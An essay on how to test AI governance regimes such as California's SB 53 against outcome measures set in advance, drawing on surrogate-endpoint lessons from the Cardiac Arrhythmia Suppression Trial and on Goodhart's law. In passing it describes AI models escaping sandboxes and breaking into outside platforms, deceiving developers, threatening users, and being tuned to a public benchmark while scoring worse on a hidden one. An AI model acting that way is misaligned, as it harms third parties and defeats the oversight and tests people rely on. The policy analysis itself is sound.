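# Testing the Claimed Safety Benefits of AI Governance Regimes Against Outcome Measures Fixed in Advance

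## What AI governance regimes promise and why the promises need testing

An AI governance regime is a set of rules or commitments on artificial intelligence, together with the bodies that apply them. Regimes can be laws, treaties, or pledges that companies can withdraw. Supporters usually say a regime will make AI safer, whether by reducing accidents and crime or by lowering the chance of a catastrophe. This safety claim is a prediction, and it can be wrong. Even if a law takes effect and every company complies, the harm may continue at the same rate as it would have without the law. Testing the claim requires choosing what to measure, preferably before the results are in, and then comparing what happened with what would have happened without the regime.

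### The main regimes

Much of the current rule-making concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, though each law defines them differently. California was the first US state to act, with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53). The law requires these companies to report critical incidents and to publish safety frameworks, which describe how they assess and limit the risks of their models. It also protects whistleblowers. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, points out that nothing yet sets a substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release.

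New York has since enacted the RAISE Act, and Illinois has enacted SB 315, which adds outside audits. WXXI News reported in October 2026 that the New York law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, credit California's SB 53 with inspiring both laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes the laws of all three states as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

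The federal government has so far not displaced state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the main federal attempts to override them in the past year, which were an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement. None of these is a statute. In September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), the accord is voluntary and relies largely on measures such as internal and external auditors who assess safety.

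The European Union's AI Act is binding, and part of it covers general-purpose models, which can serve many different tasks. The developers' own safety frameworks are older than the state laws. By February 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had publicly committed to practices such as risk assessments and staged deployments (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*).

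| Regime | Status in December 2026 | Safety benefit claimed |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | "generating more evidence about AI risks to inform future policies" (Ziosi and colleagues) |
| New York, RAISE Act | Enacted, takes effect January 1, 2027 | Evidence that "can help policymakers make better decisions" (Ziosi and colleagues, on frameworks of this type) |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Enacted | Audits help because, as models grow more powerful, "it's harder to conduct oversight of them" (Nat Purser, an advocate of mandatory audits in general, in AP) |
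| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | In force, with duties on these models since August 2025 | "a high level of protection of health, safety, fundamental rights" (Article 1 of the Act) |
| White House accord | Signed September 2026, voluntary | Auditors inside and outside the companies assess safety; Trump speaks of "self-policing" (AP) |
| Developers' safety frameworks | In use; SB 53 obliges frontier developers to publish theirs | Companies find and limit risks through "risk assessments and staged deployments" (Casper and colleagues) |

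Few of these claims name a harm that should become rarer. Most promise better information or oversight and leave the reader to assume that safety will follow. SB 53 is hard to test because people describe its purpose differently. Ziosi and colleagues say it exists to produce evidence for later policy. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, called it a law to prevent accidents, cybercrimes and other catastrophic outcomes, and added that the tech industry's lobbying had weakened it. Counting accidents is the wrong way to test whether the law produces evidence, and published frameworks prove very little about whether it prevents accidents.

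Proposals for stricter rules come with stronger safety claims. On November 18, 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, released recommendations, none of them yet law, for binding safety standards, independent testing and emergency shutdown orders. They would also let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) says the cap is meant to reduce the risk of catastrophic harm. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin thinks the package, with serious implementation, "might actually reduce the risk that we face".

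Opponents of a regime also predict its effects, and their predictions need the same testing. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads a technology industry association, warned that inconsistent state requirements could drive some services out of states where compliance becomes too difficult.

### Activity, outcome and effect

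Suppose a state requires every developer to hire an outside engineer to inspect its sandboxes, the sealed environments in which it tests new models. Models broke out of these sandboxes 20 times in the year before the rule and 12 times in the year after it, when the engineers carried out 50 inspections. The inspections are the regime's activity, and the 12 break-outs are the outcome. The effect of the rule is the difference between that outcome and what would have happened without the rule. If the makers of sandbox software fixed a common flaw during the same year, and that alone would have reduced break-outs to 15, then the rule prevented three break-outs, not the eight suggested by a simple before-and-after comparison.

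The figure of 15 is the counterfactual, what would have happened without the regime. Nobody can observe it, so an evaluator has to estimate it, usually from places, firms or periods that the rule does not cover. Making that estimate is most of the difficulty of testing a regime. The counterfactual can also rise. If models are improving fast, break-outs might have climbed to 40 without the rule and to 30 with it. The rule would then have prevented ten break-outs in a year, even though the number recorded rose by 50%, from 20 to 30.

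People in this debate often make counterfactual claims but seldom label them as such. The announcement of the California recommendations, as carried by Random Lengths News, warned that without stronger governance "the risk of catastrophic events will mount". This claim is about what would happen if the state did nothing, so a later rise or fall in incidents would not by itself confirm or refute it.

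To measure one law's effect, we have to compare outcomes under it with what would have happened if that law were absent and all other laws were still in force. For example, California's attorney general is suing OpenAI over the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he alleges a public nuisance and a violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law. Both grounds would exist without SB 53, so any extra care developers take because they fear such suits is not an effect of SB 53.

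Deterrence occurs when someone avoids harmful conduct because they fear a penalty or retaliation, such as a lawsuit. Prevention is broader and means stopping a harm by any route, including requirements, blocked access and early warning. An engineer who finds and closes a hole in a sandbox has prevented a break-out, even if nobody feared a penalty. If a developer tightens its sandboxes to avoid a fine, that is deterrence. The two need separate evidence, because a finding that larger fines changed nobody's behavior would count against deterrence but wouldn't show whether inspections are useful.

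Pre-specification means fixing the measures, the comparison and the analysis before anyone can know the results. It is needed because a complicated rule nearly always improves some number. In the sandbox example, supporters could point to the drop from 20 to 12, while opponents could point to a rise in minor faults, which the inspectors found only because they had started looking. Each side could then insist that its number was the one that mattered all along. A dated plan that sets break-outs as the measure and specifies how the evaluator will estimate the counterfactual prevents most of that dispute.

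### How often laws surprise their authors

Testing would be unnecessary if laws reliably did what their drafters expected. In *How Predictable Are Laws?*, published in Construction Physics, Brian Potter tried to measure how often they do. He randomly selected five US federal laws of at least ten pages from each year between 1976 and 2023 and had an AI model (Claude Opus 4.8) research each one. The model identified what people had expected of the law, using only sources from the time, such as the bill text, signing statements, budget estimates and press coverage. It then estimated what the law actually did and scored the gap from −10 to +10, with negative scores for smaller effects than expected and positive scores for larger ones. A score of −5 or +5 meant that the law had materially missed or exceeded its main expected outcome, or had produced a significant effect that nobody anticipated.

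Of the 239 laws with a score, 95 (40%) were within one point of expectations. Another 49 were two to four points below expectations, and 68 were two to four points above. The remaining 27 (about 11%) differed from expectations by five points or more.

Laws can have much larger or smaller effects than expected. The National Environmental Policy Act was mostly a statement of aspirations, and its drafters added the requirement for environmental impact statements at the last minute, with little discussion in Congress. The requirement now forces projects through years of study and gives opponents their main ground for suing. Official forecasters expected the tax provision behind the 401(k) retirement account to have a "negligible" effect on revenue, but by fiscal 2014 it was costing the US government an estimated $61.4 billion a year. By contrast, several recent California laws meant to speed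 up housing construction had little or no impact on supply, according to a pro-housing group that wanted them to succeed.

Potter concludes that most federal laws do roughly what people expect, and his figures don't support blanket cynicism about AI laws. He also calls the results preliminary, since he kept finding effects that the model had missed. The scoring compares results with expectations and has no counterfactual, so a law can score zero because the expected result happened for some other reason. The score also depends heavily on what one takes the law to have promised. The Indoor Radon Abatement Act of 1988 set a long-term national goal of indoor air as free of radon as the air outside. Its programs survived, but indoor exposure did not improve, partly because almost all of the programs were voluntary. The law scored a mild −2, on the assumption that nobody had really expected to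 reach the goal. Someone who read the goal literally would have scored it much lower. The same argument could easily arise over the White House accord in ten years, and writing down now what the accord's supporters expect of it would avoid that.

### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

Some people want the evidence before a rule exists. Their argument became prominent in 2024 during the debate over SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most powerful AI models to run safety tests, undergo annual outside audits and keep the ability to shut their models down promptly. The newsletter Transformer reported a sudden rise in calls for "evidence-based" policy, many of them from critics of the bill who doubted that AI models could ever pose catastrophic risks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and asked for risk management based on science and fact.

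Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors gave the most developed version of the position in a 2024 article, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They held that scientific understanding should inform AI policy, and that policymakers should adopt highly committal measures only for risks that meet a high evidentiary standard. The case for this standard is that a rule against a danger that turns out to be minor still has drawbacks, and can divert attention from a better-documented harm.

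Casper and colleagues answered that article in February 2025, arguing mainly that the available evidence is a biased sample. Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, for example, the company never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also much harder to measure than others. An unprecedented disaster leaves no data until it happens, and the space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before the one that destroyed it. Policymakers who act only on existing evidence will therefore systematically neglect some risks, especially where companies have the most to hide.

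The historical half of the argument is that industries have used calls for evidence to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor urged the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and Casper and colleagues set his words beside nearly interchangeable ones from the debates over climate change and SB 1047. They also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who turned against the industry's campaign: "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". In their account, industries used the same method over acid rain and the ozone layer. This history shows that calls for evidence can be a delaying tactic, but not that any particular call is one, and Casper and colleagues warn against treating everyone who makes such calls as a single camp. Their complaint that five of the article's seventeen authors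 had not disclosed ties to for-profit companies is a fair criticism of its disclosure, but the argument about delay has to be judged without it.

The paper draws a more useful distinction between two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, and process regulation limits how they go about it, for example through duties to register models, document risks and report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, though not always a decisive one. They think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these rules produce the missing evidence and impose little burden if they prove unnecessary. A company that has to register a harmless model, for example, loses some time on paperwork. SB 53 is nearly all process regulation, while the proposed cap on recursive self-improvement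 is clearly substantive.

The two sides have since moved closer. In a 2025 restatement, Bommasani and a partly different group of co-authors acknowledged that people have at times used the language of evidence to justify inaction, as with tobacco. They also asked governments to require more disclosure and to monitor harms after release. The two sides still disagree about how much proof a highly committal rule should need.

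Newsom, who vetoed SB 1047, now recommends that the state itself have the power to order shutdowns, after dozens of incidents in which models escaped their test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. This could be read as evidence changing a politician's mind, as the advocates of evidence had asked, or equally as evidence arriving only through damage to third parties, as Casper and colleagues had feared. Neither reading settles the 2024 argument, because critics of SB 1047 mainly disputed claims about mass casualties and weapons, which are different harms from break-ins.

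A rule can operate while evaluators gather evidence about its effects, and the results can then inform a decision to keep, change or repeal it. Requiring proof first would by default leave no rule in place for as long as the argument lasts. Some of the work still has to happen before the rule takes effect, since an evaluator can't go back later and record a baseline that nobody measured. Ziosi and colleagues already describe California's law as an experiment that can inform federal policy, and Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator, calls the states "laboratories of democracy" in Keith's report. That description seems too generous so far, because three states with similar laws offer little contrast with one another, and an experiment also needs someone to record the measurements.

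Part of the objection still applies after a rule is adopted. The companies under a regime hold much of the data that would show whether it works, so selective disclosure can distort an evaluation of a rule as well as the case for adopting it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence in public comments to US federal agencies, discusses the related danger of information capture, in which regulated parties gain control over decisions through the volume and complexity of what they submit.

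Testing a rule also risks giving its opponents an unsound argument for repeal. A small or short study may find no effect because it had little chance of detecting one, and opponents can then claim that the rule does not work. This is most likely with rules against rare catastrophes, because a decade would probably pass without a disaster whether or not the rule existed. For a test to be fair, researchers have to specify in advance which results would count against the rule and which would be inconclusive.

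The speed of AI development is a harder problem, because a careful five-year study of SB 53 could end up describing models that nobody uses any more. Fiefia said that "three years is a lifetime in AI" when objecting to a proposed three-year ban on state rules, and the remark also applies to evaluation. Process rules help somewhat, because incident reports and published frameworks provide data as soon as the duties begin, and an evaluator who has planned for them can report early.

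## Turning a promise into a claim that can fail

An evaluator can only plan a test of a claim that is specific enough to be proved wrong. "Outside inspections will make AI safer" is too vague. If break-outs rise after the inspections start, a supporter can say that break-outs would have risen more without the inspections, or that the inspections reduced some other danger. A testable version has seven parts, shown in the table for the sandbox inspections with invented numbers.

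| Part | Sandbox inspections |
|---|---|
| Rule | An outside engineer inspects each developer's sandboxes every quarter |
| Who must comply | Companies in the state that train frontier models |
| Outcome | Break-outs that reach a computer outside the company |
| Direction and size | At least 30% fewer |
| Date | Over the first two years of the rule |
| Comparison | The number expected without the rule, estimated from developers in other states |
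| Refuting result | Evidence precise enough to rule out a reduction of 10% or more |

The text of a law usually includes the first two parts, but its supporters have to supply the rest, and they often don't. When Governor Newsom signed SB 53, Economic Security California Action, a co-sponsor, praised the bill's "common-sense transparency and safety standards" in a press release, *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025), without saying which harms would become rarer or by when.

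If the claim doesn't state a size, a reduction of 1% would count as success, and if it doesn't state a date, supporters can always say the benefit is still to come. The refuting result is deliberately stricter than "anything under 30%". Supporters who sign up to the table agree to concede that the rule failed only if the evidence rules out even a modest benefit. A reduction of 20% would mean only that the rule helps less than promised, and an inconclusive study would not refute the claim.

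*Mapping AI Policy*, a primer from the Institute for Law & AI, gives legislators similar advice on drafting rules. It argues that the more precisely they identify the harm and the actor best placed to prevent it, the more likely a rule is to work.

### Four kinds of claim

To test a claim that a law prevents harm, an evaluator has to count the harm. Teri Olle, whose organization co-sponsored SB 1047 and SB 53, made such a claim in a statement released by Senator Scott Wiener's office, saying that under SB 1047 California "can prevent serious harm without compromising our ability to innovate".

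Claims about deterrence need evidence about how companies behave. In a press release from another co-sponsor, Encode AI (2025), the software entrepreneur Steve Newman said that measures like those in SB 53 would "deter egregious practices". If he is right, companies should avoid those practices more when they have more to fear from being caught. Counting injuries could miss this effect, since a company may abandon a reckless practice before it hurts anyone.

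A third kind of claim is that a rule will produce information. Before SB 53 took effect, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) described its duties as "evidence-generating transparency measures" in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*. To test this kind of claim, an evaluator has to find out whether people outside the companies learned something they would not otherwise have known, early enough to use it. The last kind of claim is that a rule will delay a dangerous capability. To test it, the evaluator compares when the capability arrived with when it would have arrived without the rule.

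A law can produce information about AI risks without reducing harm, so success on the first claim doesn't establish the second. The Carnegie report *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al.) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence, but it also forecasts that AI incidents will become "more frequent and consequential" as models improve. The law could therefore serve that purpose while harm rises. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature an annual, anonymized summary of the critical incidents it has reviewed. Suppose it reviews 40 well-documented incidents in one year and 80 in the next. Officials would know much more about AI risks, but the figures would not support a claim that SB 53 prevents harm. Information reduces harm only if somebody acts on it, for example if a developer fixes a flaw after learning about a competitor's accident.

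SB 53 could also fail to inform, because the office could receive very few reports even in a year with many break-outs. According to the bill analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), a break-out that injures nobody counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes more than $1 billion in damage, or if the model deceived its developer in a way that materially increased the risk of catastrophe.

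### From rule to conduct to harm

A claim that a rule prevents harm depends on a chain of events:

rule → coverage → compliance → changed conduct → smaller hazard → less harm

The chain can break at any of the five arrows, and SB 53 illustrates most of the ways.

1. **The rule misses the company that causes the harm.** SB 53's main duties apply to developers that have over $500 million in annual revenue and train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Three business groups objected, in a letter that the Assembly Committee reproduced, that small companies can build comparably risky models, and gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example.
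2. **Companies don't comply, and nobody notices.** ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) complains that the law has "no systematic way to verify compliance" and leaves enforcement to press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Legislators had removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.
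3. **Companies comply without changing anything.** Anthropic wrote in support of SB 53 that the bill would formalize practices that it and many other frontier developers already followed.
4. **The change has no bearing on the hazard.** SB 53 makes developers explain how they manage catastrophic risks but sets no particular standard. A company could describe a weak sandbox accurately and keep using it.
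5. **The harm moves elsewhere.** Criminals who lose access to one company's model may switch to a model that the rule doesn't cover.

All five links have to hold. If each had an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold only about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). The 80% figure is illustrative, but the way the probabilities multiply is a reason to be wary of arguments that skip the steps between a sensible duty and a safer world.

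The third break is hard to recognize. Anthropic also argued that without SB 53, developers could face growing incentives to "dial back" their safety programs to compete. If that is right, the law's benefit is keeping conduct from getting worse. We would then see unchanged conduct whether the law worked or did nothing, and could tell the two apart only by comparison with companies outside the law.

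### Three real statements, rewritten

The statements below come from a sponsor of SB 53, the head of an AI company, and opponents of SB 53. Unless noted otherwise, the numbers and dates in the rewritten versions are illustrative additions, and the speakers might well choose different ones.

Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, a co-sponsor, said in Encode AI's press release that SB 53 ensures "visibility into how AI developers are keeping their AI systems secure and Californians safe". This is a claim about information, and one testable version is:

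> SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new frontier model. By the end of 2027, outside readers of these documents will be able to answer, on average, at least three more of ten fixed questions about catastrophic risk than they could from the same companies' 2025 documents. This gain will be at least two questions larger than the gain for developers without this duty. Evidence that rules out a difference of one question or more will refute the claim.

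The questions might include whether the model crossed the developer's own danger threshold and whether anyone outside the company tested it. SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026 (Orzechowski, Touma and colleagues, 2026), so an evaluator can still build the baseline from documents that companies published in 2025. The comparison is the weak part, because there may be very few developers who train models this large and earn less than $500 million. Woodside's wording also presupposes that developers are keeping Californians safe, which is a separate claim about harm that better documents wouldn't establish.

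Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, supplied the best-known claim about time in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). People can easily misremember it as a prediction that slowing down would buy a year or two. He actually wrote that "if slowing down bought us even an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities, and if developers used that time to advance alignment (making models reliably do what their developers intend), "we could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". With two conditions attached, the sentence survives almost any outcome. To test it, somebody has to name a rule and predict that both conditions will hold:

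Suppose that from January 2028 US law makes developers wait 90 days before they use a powerful new model to build its successor. A testable claim about this rule could have two parts. The first model that can seize a simulated network of 10,000 computers and hold it for a week will arrive at least 12 months later than the trend before the rule predicts, and developers will double the share of computing power they spend on alignment research during that delay. Evidence that the delay was under three months, or that the share did not rise, would refute the claim.

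The 12-month figure is the lower end of Amodei's range, and the 90-day figure comes from his later proposal for a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, as described in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). With a 90-day wait for each generation of models, gaining a year would take about four generations, assuming developers make no other progress while they wait. Anthropic has also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, or roughly a ninth of a year. That delays the frontier only if no competitor gets there first.

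The rewritten claim leaves out how far the risk would fall, which would take a numerical forecast. People who favor slowing down also disagree about the size of that drop. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. This conflicts with the September essay's sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where Amodei says that the right choices can make the risks "very small". It doesn't strictly contradict the September essay itself, since an extra year could halve a large risk and still leave a large one. Each side could state now which alignment problems it expects to remain unsolved after one extra year.

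The opponents' statement comes from the business groups' letter on SB 53. They were worried about the confidential summaries that large developers must send to the Office of Emergency Services on the risks of models they use internally. Unless the state had "ironclad safeguards" against criminals and foreign adversaries, they wrote, "these transparency requirements could unintentionally make us less safe". A version that can fail is:

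> By the end of 2028, attackers will steal at least one of these summaries from the state and use it in an attack they could not have carried out with information from elsewhere. The claim fails if outside security specialists examine the office's systems every year and find no such theft.

The yearly examination is necessary because an undetected theft would otherwise look like no theft, and so like a refutation. The word "ironclad" in the original wording also makes the claim hard to refute, because if no theft occurs, perhaps the safeguards were ironclad, whereas any theft would mean they evidently were not. One theft would show that the danger was real, but to show that the law made people less safe overall, the opponents would also have to weigh the theft against any harm the law prevented.

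Some predictions about a bill can't be tested because the bill never becomes law. CCIA (2024), a technology trade association that also signed the SB 53 letter, warned that SB 1047 would hamper businesses building AI that could protect people from dangerous models developed elsewhere. Newsom vetoed the bill.

### When every result counts as success

The most common way to protect a safety claim from failure is to count every result in its favor. Supporters of a rule say that it works after a year without incidents and that it must be stronger after an incident. Opponents can do the same, arguing that a year without incidents shows the rule was unnecessary and that an incident shows it is useless.

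These responses can't all be sound, for a reason that is simple arithmetic. Suppose someone gives a rule a 50% chance of working. They think a year without break-outs has a probability of 80% if the rule works and 60% if it doesn't, so the overall chance of a quiet year is 70%. By Bayes' rule, a quiet year should raise their confidence that the rule works to 0.40/0.70, or 57%, and a year with a break-out should lower it to 0.10/0.30, or 33%. Weighted by how likely each kind of year is, the two figures average out to the 50% they started with:

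0.57 × 0.70 + 0.33 × 0.30 ≈ 0.50

Whatever numbers one starts from, if a quiet year is evidence that the rule works, a break-out has to be evidence that it doesn't. In this example the quiet year is rather weak evidence, because it was likely whether or not the rule worked.

Saying after an incident that "the rule must be stronger" makes a new claim about a different rule. The existing rule may be too weak, but it may also target the wrong conduct, and then strengthening it would be wasted effort. Calls for stronger rules can still be reasonable. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Amodei had backed the transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois before he wrote that transparency was no longer enough. He pointed to the capabilities of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. His argument did not depend on the earlier laws having failed,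 but it included no evidence about whether they had achieved anything.

Stating in advance which result would refute a claim keeps both sides from choosing their interpretation after they see the results. Suppose the sandbox inspections run for two years and the evidence rules out a reduction in break-outs of 10% or more. Supporters may still propose monthly inspections, but they have to admit that the quarterly ones did not produce the promised reduction, and they need a new prediction for the monthly ones. If break-outs instead fall by 35% against the agreed comparison, opponents who accepted that comparison beforehand can no longer say that the fall would have happened anyway.

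Supporters could still say that the rule was never properly applied, and sometimes they will be right. The claim should therefore specify beforehand whether it concerns the rule as the state enforces it or the rule under full compliance. A legislature deciding whether to keep a law usually needs a claim about the rule as enforced, and poor compliance counts against that claim.

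## Choosing the outcome measures

An evaluator of the sandbox inspections could count them more cheaply and quickly than the break-outs, but could not tell from 50 completed inspections how many break-outs had occurred.

### Five levels of measure

The possible measures cover each step from the rule to the harm it is meant to prevent, and those closer to the harm generally take longer and cost more to collect. The table gives an example of each step for a state law like SB 53, with rough estimates of cost and delay.

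| Level | Example for a frontier AI law | Cost | Delay | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Documents filed | Number of developers that publish a safety framework | A few days of reading | Weeks | Whether the documents are true |
| 2. Compliance | Share of developers that do what their framework promises | High, because someone needs access to company records | About a year | Whether the law required anything new |
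| 3. Changed conduct | Days of outside testing before each release, compared with the year before the law | Moderate, mostly interviews and records | One or two model releases | Whether the extra testing makes the models less dangerous |
| 4. Warning signs | Break-outs that the developer contains before they reach anyone else | High, because companies hold the logs | One to three years | Whether fewer warnings mean less harm |
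| 5. Harm | Losses of outside organizations from break-ins by AI models | Moderate if victims or insurers keep records | Several years, or decades for a catastrophe | Whether some other harm rose |

Measures at every level need a comparison with places or firms that the law doesn't cover. Counts of warning signs and harm also rise when people look harder for them.

The first three levels are still useful for explaining a result. If break-ins continue after a law takes effect, an evaluator who recorded only break-ins can't tell whether companies ignored the law or obeyed it and it didn't help.

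The right outcome also depends on the claim being tested, so it is not always harm. A doctor who tests a painkiller on dying patients measures their pain, because survival would not show whether the drug works. Likewise, a test of the claim that SB 53 produces evidence should measure what outsiders learned. That measure is a proxy only when people use it to argue that the law prevents harm.

### When an easier measure can stand in for harm

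A surrogate measure stands in for the harm of interest and is easier to observe. Medical researchers have used surrogates for decades, for reasons that apply equally to AI. DeMets, Psaty and Fleming explain in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* that a trial of how patients feel, function or survive takes so many resources that researchers look for designs with fewer patients and shorter follow-up. Researchers may then measure cholesterol or tumor size instead.

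According to Fleming and DeMets, in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*, this substitution works only if a treatment's effects on the surrogate reliably predict its effects on the outcome that matters. DeMets, in *Role of Surrogate Outcome Measures in Clinical Trials*, splits the condition in two. The surrogate must predict the outcome, and it must also capture all of the treatment's effects on that outcome. For an AI rule, the second part looks like this:

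P(harm | surrogate, rule) = P(harm | surrogate)

Once we know the value of the surrogate, learning whether the rule applied should not change our estimate of the probability of harm.

Checking that a surrogate predicts harm, as people often do, isn't enough, because a rule can improve the surrogate and still increase harm. Suppose, as an invented example, that three companies outside a rule score 60, 70 and 80 on a safety test and have 12, 10 and 8 incidents, while three companies under the rule score 70, 80 and 90 and have 14, 12 and 10 incidents. Within each group, higher scores correlate perfectly with fewer incidents. But if the two groups were alike beforehand, the rule raised the average score from 70 to 80 and the average number of incidents from 10 to 12. This could happen if the companies under the rule took engineers off sandbox maintenance to prepare for the test.

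A surrogate can fail through a side effect like this, or because it doesn't cause the harm at all. Careful companies may write longer safety frameworks, but making a careless company write a longer one won't make it careful. A rule may also affect only one of several causes of the harm. For example, training a model to refuse requests for hacking help does little to prevent a model from escaping its containment without any request.

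### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

A heart attack often damages the heart's muscle and electrical system, and many survivors then have extra, early heartbeats. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, a philosophical study of industry influence on research, explains why doctors worried about them. The extra beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the heart stops pumping, and survivors who had many of them were more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs suppressed the beats, so it seemed reasonable to expect the drugs to save lives.

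The trial began in 1987 and tested three of these drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine. Flecainide had by then been on the US market for two years as a treatment for a more serious rhythm disorder, according to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*. Researchers first gave the drugs openly to heart attack survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour but few or no symptoms. Only patients whose extra beats fell by 80–90% went on to the main comparison, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *The CAST trial*. By March 30, 1989, 1,727 of 2,309 recruits had passed this stage, and the researchers had randomly assigned them to an active drug or a placebo. The drugs had therefore already reduced extra beats, the surrogate measure, in every patient the researchers compared.

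The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the results after an average of ten months. Of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide, 56 had died (7.7%), against 22 of 725 on placebo (3.0%). Nonfatal cardiac arrests and deaths from arrhythmia, which the drugs were meant to prevent, numbered 33 on the drugs and 9 on placebo. The researchers stopped this part of the trial. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) puts the final count at 63 deaths among 755 patients on the two drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

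The final analysis found no difference between the groups in fainting, repeat heart attacks, heart failure or several other nonfatal events. An evaluator who measured one of these seemingly more serious events instead of extra heartbeats would still have missed the danger. The researchers could not explain why the drugs killed people.

*The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) continued with moricizine and changed its protocol to enroll patients at greater risk of serious arrhythmias. That part of the trial also ended early because more patients on the drug died.

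The original argument was right that extra heartbeats predicted sudden death and that the drugs suppressed those beats. Researchers discovered the error because they counted deaths and compared them with deaths in a placebo group. Without that group, a death rate of 7.7% among heart attack survivors could easily have been mistaken for the normal course of the disease.

The trial doesn't show that every surrogate misleads, and people have applied even its medical findings too broadly. According to a recent review, *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, doctors extended the result to many kinds of heart disease that the trial never covered. Similarly, a surrogate that works in one setting might not work in another. Even if more outside testing reduced break-outs under one AI law, it might not do so under another, or for a later generation of models.

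### Safety benchmarks as surrogates

A safety benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks for testing whether AI models behave dangerously. Benchmark scores are tempting surrogate outcome measures because anyone with access to a model can produce them quickly.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks. They found that 81% test only known risks that the designers defined in advance, and just two benchmarks test for unforeseen kinds of failure. 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates, so a mild insult can count as much as a workable plan for an attack. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels.

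A pass rate also ignores how often people make the requests in the test. Yu and colleagues propose a correction:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries of that kind

They apply it to Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, with query shares from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The model refused 97.8% of the test prompts about self-harm and 95.1% of those about hate, which looks like nearly equal safety. But self-harm made up 0.05% of real queries and hate 0.14%. The formula therefore gives about 11 unrefused self-harm queries per million and about 69 unrefused hate queries, a sixfold difference. (The published results for violence and sexual content don't fit the formula, apparently because the query shares of the two categories have changed places.)

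The corrected number is better, but it is still a surrogate for harm because it does not measure what the user did with the answer or how bad the result was. Yu and colleagues warn that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm.

A state could require AI developers to make their models refuse 99% of the hacking requests in a public benchmark, and every developer could meet that target. Some criminals would rephrase their requests or switch to a model the law doesn't cover. The models may also refuse to help security staff find holes in their own systems, so some holes that staff would have closed may stay open. Break-ins could then rise while every score improves, just as some heart drugs reduced extra heartbeats but increased deaths. Benchmark scores can't rule this out. To rely on the score, an evaluator would need evidence that earlier increases in it led to fewer break-ins,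 and AI rules are probably too new for anyone to have much of that evidence.

### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

A surrogate that works can stop working once companies have something to gain from it. In the 1970s the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when policymakers use it for control. The American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more officials base decisions on a social statistic, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the work it was meant to monitor. Yu and colleagues think the fixed metrics of AI benchmarks invite both problems.

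Suppose a model answers 10% of the dangerous requests in a public benchmark, and also 10% of those in a similar set that the evaluator keeps secret. The state then makes the public score a condition for selling the model. A year later the model answers 1% of the public requests and 8% of the secret ones. Dangerous answers have fallen by 90% on the public set but by only 20% on the secret one. This is an example of Goodhart's law, because the public score no longer tracks how the model handles similar requests outside the benchmark. Under Campbell's law, such a target also distorts the work it is meant to measure. Here, the safety team has spent a year on one list of requests and may have neglected other dangers it would have worked on.

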